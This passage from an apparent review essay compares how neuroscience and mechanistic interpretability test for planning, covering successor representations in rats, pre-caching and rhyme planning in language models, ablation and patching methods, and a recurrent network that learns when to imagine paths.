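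*Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* reports that Momennejad and colleagues found people had difficulty adjusting to changed transitions, and that they described this as a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". This partial difficulty doesn't prove that people rely on a successor matrix, because they might use a full model but learn about transitions more slowly than about rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a learner as one of the alternatives, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions.

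In *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) consider the overall evidence for successor representations in people and animals substantial, but say that how they are learned remains unknown. Successor representations can't be the whole explanation, since Russek and colleagues cite early experiments in which animals adapted to detours.

### Computing something now for later words

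A language model's activations at one token often help it several tokens later. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two explanations. Under "pre-caching", the model computes something because it will be useful later, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. Under "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and this happens to be useful later too.

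Ordinary training adjusts the computation at each token to improve both the prediction made there and later predictions that draw on the same activations. Wu and colleagues removed the second influence, a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but training never adjusts them to improve later predictions. If it does much worse than an ordinary model, then pre-caching, or computing information at one token for the sake of later ones, must matter.

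They first built a task that should require pre-caching. At each step, a small two-layer transformer received a random number x. Usually it only had to repeat x, but on some steps it had to output a sum over the previous ten numbers:

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

Calculating ten sines at once is hard for such a small network. Calculating one at each step and storing it is much easier, even though the current step doesn't need it. The ordinary model learned to do this. When 30% of steps required the sum, its error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. When only 1% of steps required it, the ordinary model's error was 0.096 and the myopic model's was 1.10. At that rate, there was about a 90% chance that no later step would use a given sine. Probes also found the current sine in the ordinary model's activations after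 the first layer, where it could not have been a simple copy of the input.

Wu and colleagues then trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 on ordinary text. Lower loss means better predictions:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| New model that optimizes only the next token but reads the ordinary model's earlier activations | 3.26 |
| Model that sees only the current token | 5.33 |

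Access to earlier tokens lowered the loss by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93 with myopic training, so the myopic model got about 94% of the benefit without being trained to prepare for later tokens. The third row shows how much worse the ordinary model does at the current token because it is also trained to help with later ones. A model without this tradeoff had a loss only 0.02 lower. Both results favor breadcrumbs for a model of this size.

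Pre-caching mattered more in larger models. In the Pythia family, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. This evidence is less direct because the experiment started from models that had already had ordinary training, so the gap may partly reflect how well each model adapted to the new procedure. The training texts were only 64 tokens long, too short to reveal preparation for a later paragraph. Even the largest model tested is small by current standards.

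A model may also prepare more when the task requires it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* found that in a path-finding task, models' computations before the first output token contained a comparatively large amount of information about much later tokens. In text generated from a formal grammar, this information declined steadily for tokens further ahead.

Wu and colleagues describe larger models as "planning for the future", but pre-caching and planning are different. A network that stores a sine in case it needs it later has not compared any options. A model could also plan without pre-caching. If the representation of "accountant" helps a model choose "an", it is useful for the next token, so even myopic training would encourage it. Hanna and Ameisen similarly note that Wu and colleagues focused on representations that don't help with the next token. The small gap in GPT-2 is therefore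 good evidence against preparation that takes away from predicting the next token, but weak evidence against planning that also helps predict it.

### Tests that separate the rivals

Tests that change rewards or paths are the most precise available, because each alternative to planning stores something different. Four other tests examine how the system reaches its choice. The predictions below assume that the system learns about a change only where it occurs and must then choose immediately.

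| Test | Settled intention | Cached policy | Stored successor matrix | Planning at the time of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reward changes | Keeps the old goal | Repeats the old choice | Usually switches | Switches |
| A distant path is blocked | Keeps the old route | Repeats the old choice | Repeats the old choice | Switches |
| Options not taken | Need not represent them | Need not represent their outcomes | Represents likely places, averaged together | Represents distinct courses of action |
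| Evaluation before commitment | None at this stage | Looks up a stored preference | Combines stored visits with current rewards | Predicts consequences, which then change the preference |
| Extra time to compute | No better choice | No better choice | No better choice | Often a better choice |
| A new goal is imposed | New steps only if the intention leaves them open | New steps only if it has a stored policy for that goal | New steps if it knows the way | New steps that suit the goal |

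Some of these predictions depend on timing, because Russek and colleagues also simulated systems that use replay during rest to update a stored matrix. In the three-room maze, replaying the step from A to B after the door was locked would correct the row for A. The rat would then avoid the maze on its next trial without planning at the entrance. A test for planning at the moment of choice would therefore have to leave no time for replay between the change and the choice.

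New problems can serve the same purpose as changed ones. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people solved problems on fully visible maps and never saw the same map twice. A stored policy or successor matrix is unlikely to explain their success, because either would take a long time to learn. This argument is weaker for an artificial network that has trained on millions of similar puzzles, since a learned policy can generalize to new ones.

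Representing an option that is not taken is evidence of planning only if it affects the choice. Theta sweeps can alternate between two arms even at a forced turn, where the animal has no choice to make. Haiku switched to "habit" when researchers suppressed "rabbit", which shows that it had an alternative available but not that it had compared the two. The Sokoban network provides better evidence, because its stored routes suppress each other and a blocked route loses strength before the agent follows it.

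A system can evaluate its options and still choose badly. Nainani and colleagues found that on some programming tasks, Gemma-2-2B planned toward a wrong answer or chose the wrong plan from several competing ones.

A benefit from extra time, as in the Sokoban agent, is less specific evidence of planning, because extra time can also improve a system's analysis of the present situation. The final test, which the rhyme experiments used, can reveal preparation. However, a system with stored routes to many goals would also pass, so passing is weak evidence that the system compared those goals.

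### Strict and lenient definitions

Researchers who agree on all these results may still disagree about whether a system plans. On a strict view, a system plans only if it has a model of what its actions lead to and compares several possible courses of action before it acts. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Planning* quotes two definitions of this kind. Michael Arbib's requires generating and comparing different courses of action before choosing one, and Klaus Krippendorff's requires deciding among descriptions of the alternatives before starting on any of them.

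*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes decision tree search as the main framework for studying human planning. In a decision tree, each possible action leads to a new branch, and the planner follows some of the branches to see where they end.

*Planning in the brain* (Mattar and Lengyel, 2022) starts from a much broader definition. Planning means selecting actions "in terms of the desirability of their outcomes", as quoted in *Local prediction-learning in high-dimensional spaces enables neural networks to plan* (Stöckl, Yang and Maass, 2024). This doesn't specify how the system predicts the outcomes or whether it considers more than one course of action, so read literally, it covers the rat with the successor matrix.

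Mattar and Lengyel use the broad definition to compare many algorithms, and their review of the evidence points to a fairly traditional one. They conclude that brains represent future states in a "focused, depth-limited, and serial" way, which roughly means considering a few promising futures, one after another, a limited number of steps ahead. They also think the data are too limited to identify the algorithm in more detail.

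Stöckl and colleagues make the case for a lenient view with a working example. Their network learns a map by predicting what it will observe after each action. Every state and every action becomes a list of numbers, and the network scores an action a by how well it points from the current state s toward the goal s*:

u(a) = (s* − s) · v_a

The list v_a is the change that the network predicts the action will cause. In an invented two-dimensional example, the goal is at (3, 1) and the network is at (0, 0). Moving east, (1, 0), scores 3, and moving north, (0, 1), scores 1, so the network goes east. If it can't go east, it goes north. If the goal moves, the scores change immediately. In abstract networks of connected points, this method found paths almost as short as those from standard search algorithms, without working out a complete path.

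This is a strong argument against treating search as the only way to plan. The network uses learned predictions, compares the available actions and adapts to new goals. But its formula accounts only for which actions are possible in the current state. If a door three steps ahead were locked, the scores would stay the same until the network reached the door or updated its map. In this respect, the network resembles the rat that enters the maze despite having found the door locked.

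Other researchers loosen different parts of the strict definition. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* proposes that in familiar surroundings, connections between neurons could evaluate many possible futures in parallel, which would be faster than searching them one by one. Planning would still require evaluating alternatives, but not searching them in sequence. According to Neurobriefs' *Planning in the Brain* (2026), a recent review by Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw defines planning more broadly, as a family of processes in which mental simulation serves learning. Replay during rest would then count as planning even if the animal faced no decision.

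Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions for latent planning are strict about causes, but a model could meet both without ever considering a second word. Basso (2013), in *Planning, prospective memory, and decision-making*, objects to definitions that describe human planning as working backward from a fixed goal, because research suggests that people's initial idea of the goal is accurate only in particular circumstances.

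The lenient view is right that planning needs neither a separate, explicit model nor a step-by-step search. The Sokoban network has neither, yet its weights encode where a pushed box will go and remove routes that can't work. But if every learned prediction counts as planning, we can't say what the rat at the locked door fails to do. It knows that A leads to B and that B is a dead end, but it doesn't combine the two facts. It would combine them if it formed courses of action and evaluated their consequences, so the definition should keep these two requirements. The rhyme experiments show that some language models prepare for an ending, but they don't yet show that the models meet this standard by evaluating alternatives before choosing it.

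### Is planning a matter of degree?

Planning is clearly a matter of degree in several respects. A system can look two steps ahead or twenty, consider two options or many, and do more or less of the computation before it has to choose. *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* places "background planning" between full models and cached predictions, because a system that plans this way uses a model to compute predictions in advance and then stores them. The systems that Russek and colleagues simulated fall at other points in this range. One stores the successor matrix, another updates it through replay, and a third recalculates it from one-step transitions before each choice. An animal could also use a stored prediction for the distant future and work out only the next few steps.

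Particular tests can still have clear results. The rat outside the three-room maze, using its stored matrix, will enter after the door between B and C is locked, whatever its learning rate. More training with the door unlocked would only strengthen the mistake. Listing the changes a system can handle without new experience is therefore more informative than giving it a single score for planning. The rat with the matrix can handle less milk in room C but not the locked door, while a rat that recalculates from one-step transitions can handle both.

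## How do the causal tests of the two fields compare?

A locked door tests a rat and a maze-solving network in the same way, because the test needs only their behavior. Tests that intervene inside the system are harder to compare. The table matches each neuroscience test with its nearest counterpart in interpretability:

| Test in animals | Test in networks | What both can show | Where the match breaks down |
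|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion or silencing of a region | Ablation of a component | The system needs the part | A brain can reorganize over days; a network's weights stay fixed unless researchers retrain it |
| Closed-loop disruption | Ablation at one position and layer | The system needs the activity at that moment | Neuroscientists have to catch an event after it starts; interpretability researchers can choose any step in advance |
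| Targeted stimulation | Steering | The added activity can change behavior | Stimulation also affects cells that nobody chose; steering changes exactly the chosen numbers, though often by unnatural amounts |
| Comparing activity before correct choices and errors | Testing probes on failures | The decoded future is linked to performance | A rat makes each error once; researchers can rerun a network's failures and intervene in them |

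A lesion destroys brain tissue, but researchers can ablate a component of a neural network in several ways. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists setting the component's activations to zero, replacing them with their average over many inputs, replacing them with values from another input, and adding noise to them. Using the average preserves the steady signal that later layers may depend on. This reduces the risk of side effects like those Otchy and colleagues saw when they suddenly silenced the motor cortex of rats.

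*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares how brain-damaged songbirds recover with how networks compensate for ablation. The birds took days to recover, whereas a network compensates within the same run, by an amount that varies from input to input. Researchers therefore can't avoid the compensation by testing the network quickly.

In both fields, comparing damage to one site with damage to two can reveal redundancy. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice, whose motor cortex holds activity that predicts the coming movement. Silencing one hemisphere displaced this activity, but it soon recovered. When the researchers silenced both, it did not recover before the end of the delay before the movement. Apparently, either hemisphere can maintain the preparation and restore it in the other. Maar and colleagues found a similar redundancy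 in Gemma 3 27B, which rhymed poorly only when they blocked both places that held the rhyme.

The timing of a disruption can matter as much as its location. In *Enhancement of encoding and retrieval functions through theta phase-specific manipulation of hippocampus*, Siegle and Wilson (2014) inhibited CA1 at chosen phases of the theta rhythm in mice that had to learn and then recall where a reward was on each trial. The mice performed better when inhibition began at the peak of theta during learning, or at the trough during recall. Removing activity can therefore improve behavior, and whether it does may depend on a timing difference of half a theta cycle. Ablating a language model's activations at every position could hide similar differences between positions.

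Stimulating a brain gives an experimenter less control than steering a neural network. Stimulation can activate neurons that nobody is recording, and *A causal inference approach of monosynapses from spike trains* (2024) reports that correlations from shared inputs persist even under strong stimulation. Surrounding activity still partly drives the stimulated neurons.

Most optogenetic experiments are more like steering than activation patching, because they switch cells on or off without copying a pattern from another occasion. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless pairs optogenetics with activation patching. Julian and colleagues came closer to patching when they reactivated cells from another setting, but they added that setting's activity without removing the activity for the current one. According to *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*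 (2024), some causal tests that are gaining prominence in research on artificial networks are often technically infeasible in brains.

### A rat cannot repeat a trial

A researcher can run a language model on a prompt, then run it again with one activation replaced and everything else the same. If the model always picks its most likely next token, any change in the text comes from the replacement. A rat that returns to a junction remembers its last visit and may be less hungry, so neuroscientists have to compare averages over many trials.

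In an invented example, a rat chooses correctly on 70 of 100 normal trials and 60 of 100 trials with stimulation. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in seven. A network can be rerun exactly on the same 100 prompts, so if its score fell from 70 to 60, the researcher would know that the intervention had caused the fall on those prompts. The researcher could also see which answers changed. If 30 correct answers became wrong and 20 wrong ones became correct, that would suggest a much larger effect than the averages do. But an exact rerun on one prompt, such as a single couplet, doesn't show that the result holds for others.

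Neuroscientists also miss most of the neural activity. Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, recorded an average of 769 cells in and next to the entorhinal cortex of 16 rats, and detected sweeps in 48% of theta cycles. In the three rats with more than 1,000 recorded cells, they detected sweeps in 73%. Sweeps therefore probably occurred in many of the cycles where none were detected. Yu and colleagues had about 105 place cells per rat, so failing to find a sweep toward the goal before a particular choice would be weak evidence that there was none.

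### What patching would demand of theta sequences

Suppose a rat approaches a fork and its hippocampus produces a sweep into the left arm. The equivalent of activation patching would replace this sweep with one into the right arm, taken from another approach to the same fork. To meet the standards that interpretability researchers apply to networks, the experiment would need the following:

- A natural donor: the replacement should reproduce the spikes of a real rightward sweep, recorded at the same place and running speed.
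- A complete replacement: the experimenter would have to silence the cells for the left arm as well as activate those for the right.
- A control with the same content: replacing one leftward sweep with another should not change the choice.
- A check on later processing: activity in regions that receive the sweep, such as the prefrontal cortex, should shift toward the right arm before the rat turns.

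A complete replacement would be very difficult. Cells outside the experimenter's control would still represent the left arm, just as an unpatched word in a movie review still expressed the original opinion. The entorhinal cortex would also still represent the left arm. Vollan and colleagues found that its sweeps run about 20 milliseconds ahead of those in the hippocampus, so other regions might already have received the leftward signal.

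By this standard, the link between well-aimed sweeps and correct choices counts as a successful probe, and disrupting the order in which place cells fire counts as an ablation with possible side effects. Neither result shows that a rat at a fork uses what its sweeps represent to choose a path.

The standard can also be too strict. A rat passes through several theta cycles on its way to the fork, so replacing one sweep might not change its choice even if it uses sweeps to compare the arms. The experimenter would have to replace every leftward sweep during the approach. A rat that relied on sweeps and normally found the two arms equally good should then choose the right arm more often, because it would no longer consider the left.

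### A forced turn for a rhyme

Neuroscientists often record activity when an animal has no choice to make. In *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*, monkeys reached for targets in mazes that sometimes left only one target accessible. On these forced trials, activity in the motor areas reflected the available choice within 100 to 200 milliseconds. The researchers recorded free and forced choices on the same day because the set of neurons they recorded could change overnight.

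*Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* describes a rat whose replay twice traced a route into an arm where it could get a shock, then one into the safe arm. All the replay events recorded near this rat's choice point came from forced trials, when it had no choice of arm. This weakens the case that the rat was deliberating, which the paper mentions as a possibility.

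The comparable observation for rhymes is that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A forced-turn control would keep this line but remove the choice of ending. Researchers could do this in two ways:

- Fix the ending: the prompt tells the model to end the next line with "rabbit". If "habit" is as active as before, its activity is not a sign that the model is considering it.
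- Remove the rhyme: the same line appears in a prompt that asks for a prose continuation. If "rabbit" is still active, "carrot" and "grab it" may be enough to evoke it without any plan for a line.

As with alternation in the hippocampus, such results would show that the activity alone is poor evidence that the model uses these words to choose an ending, though the model might still sometimes do so.

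Existing controls test something slightly different from a forced-turn control, which would keep the position the same and change whether the model has an ending to choose. Ma and Rui compared couplets with ordinary text, but these differ in more than the need to rhyme. Jacopin compared positions within poems given to small models, classifying every active feature at each one. Features that pointed toward the coming rhyme were no more common at the line break than in the middle of a line.

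Rhyme researchers could also separate the past from the future, as the eight-arm maze experiment did by moving the reward. In the rhyme experiments described earlier, the new line rhymes with the line just before it, so the last sound and the next one are the same. Suppose a poem's first two lines end in "light" and "rain", and an instruction at the start sets the rhyme scheme. With the same first two lines, the third must rhyme with "light" under ABAB and with "rain" under ABBA. If activity at the second line break only preserves the last sound, a probe should detect "-ain" under both schemes. If it prepares for the next line, the probe should detect "-ight" under ABAB.

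Patching could then show what the activity contains. The donor could be an ABAB poem whose first two lines end in "stone" and "blue", so its third line must rhyme with "stone". Researchers would copy its line-break activity into the ABBA poem with "light" and "rain". If the third line of that poem then rhymed with "stone", the patch would have transferred a sound, and if it rhymed with "light", the rule about which line to rhyme with.

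### Full access to a microprocessor

Better access to a system does not guarantee a better explanation of it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles. They could read and change all 3,510 transistors in the simulation. Because engineers know how the chip works, they could also check whether the methods gave the right answers.

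They forced one transistor at a time to stay on, then tested whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall:

| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game fails | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

Transistors needed only for Donkey Kong belong to simple circuits, such as those that add numbers, and are not specific to any game. A lesion study might still conclude that they are specialized for Donkey Kong. The lesions correctly identified which transistors each game needed, but not what the transistors did. Ablating features in a language model could mislead researchers in the same way. If ablating a feature spoiled couplets but left prose intact, the feature might still do something much more general than plan rhymes, such as retrieve the sounds of words.

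Recording the chip's activity did not reveal how it processes information. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel, although Jonas and Kording knew that the five they showed had no direct role in setting that brightness. A method that summarized the activity of all the transistors recovered two real and important signals, the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but finding them did not explain the processing.

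The experiment is a somewhat harsh test of neuroscience. Jonas and Kording call their use of the methods naive, and starting a game involves many computations at once. They point out that lesions would have been much more informative if they could also have controlled which code the chip was running. A better theory would have helped too, since they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them.

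Jenner and colleagues knew where to patch the chess network Leela because they had first guessed where it stores future moves. Hu and colleagues recommend this approach in general. They say researchers should state what operation a component performs, then predict where and when an intervention will have an effect and what it should leave unchanged.

### A network that learns when to imagine a path

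In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) built a network based on their theory of what replay might do. In this theory, the prefrontal cortex uses the hippocampus to imagine a path, then adjusts its next choice based on the result.

The network had to find a hidden reward in a small maze and return to it from new starting points as often as possible in 20 seconds. It worked as follows:

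1. At each step, it either moved one square, which took 400 milliseconds of simulated time, or imagined a path, which took 120.
2. To imagine a path, it chose up to eight actions in the way it would choose real ones, and used a learned model of the maze to predict where each would lead.
3. It then received the imagined actions as input, along with whether they had reached the goal, and chose its next step.

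The researchers built in the ability to imagine paths, but the network had to learn when imagining was worth the time. After training, it imagined paths on about 30% of its steps. It meets Bush and colleagues' definition of planning because it forms a sequence of actions, predicts the outcome and uses the prediction to choose.

Jensen and colleagues tested this last part directly. When they made the network simulate more paths before setting off, it needed fewer moves to reach the goal. The benefit was much weaker when they gave it the same computing time but withheld the simulated path and its outcome. This control separates the effect of the path's content from the effect of extra computing time, which the Sokoban test did not do when it made the agent wait.

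They also compared a path that reached the goal with one that failed, both starting from the same maze, location and internal state. Imagining the successful path made the network more likely to take that path's first step, while imagining the failed one made it less likely.

### Comparing the network with people and rats

The researchers gave a similar task to 94 people, who thought for longer when they were far from the goal and before their first move. The network imagined more paths in the same situations. Its probability of imagining a path correlated with people's thinking times at 0.19, but distance to the goal alone correlated more strongly, at 0.27. Once the researchers accounted for distance, the network's correlation fell to 0.07, which was still above chance but corresponds to only about half a percent of the remaining variation.

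They also reanalyzed recordings from rats that repeatedly returned to a Home location in a maze whose walls changed between sessions. A rat's next move matched the first step of a replayed path more often when the path reached Home without crossing a wall. This difference was not significant on trips to a reward whose location the rat didn't know.

Jensen and colleagues explain why a rat replaying a route and then following it doesn't show that replay guides the choice. An animal's intentions and history also affect what it replays, so a rat already inclined to take a good route might both replay it and follow it. In the network, they could compare two imagined paths from the same internal state, but they can't return a rat to its earlier state and give it a different replay.

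The researchers partly avoided this problem by comparing successive replays before the rat moved. If each replay improves the rat's next choice, later replays should reach Home more often. The third replay reached Home clearly more often than the first, but the evidence that the second did was weaker. One remaining explanation is that rats were less likely to replay again after a successful replay, so trials with early successes contributed fewer later replays. The researchers could correct for this in the network but not in the rats. They consider it less likely to matter in the rats because the animals had to wait 5 to 15 seconds for the next reward anyway.

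### What a resemblance to the brain can add

The network shows that imagining paths can improve choices, and that a system that plans this way produces patterns like those in the rat recordings. As with decoding, this similarity supports planning in rats only to the extent that other explanations predict the patterns less well. Replay that merely reflects an intention the rat already has could also produce some of these patterns.

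Some of the match between the network and the brain also comes from the design. Jensen and colleagues built the network to imagine paths through space, and only while it stood still, as usually happens in replay. The network learned when to imagine a path, which is more informative because they did not build that in.

Models that don't plan can also resemble the brain. The simulation by Nakano and colleagues reproduced alternating sweeps at a fork without comparing any options. Vollan and colleagues can explain the directions of sweeps with an algorithm that covers as much of the surrounding space as possible. The sweeps they recorded extended into places the rats could never enter, which fits a survey of the surroundings better than a comparison of available routes.

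A model adds more to the causal case when it predicts the result of an experiment nobody has done. Jensen and colleagues predict that replaying a path should make the prefrontal cortex favor that path if it turns out better than expected and disfavor it if it turns out worse. If an experimenter imposed a replay of a path to arm B, the rat should then choose B more often when the path leads to food and less often when it runs into a new wall. A rat that simply followed whatever path its hippocampus represented would head for B in both cases.
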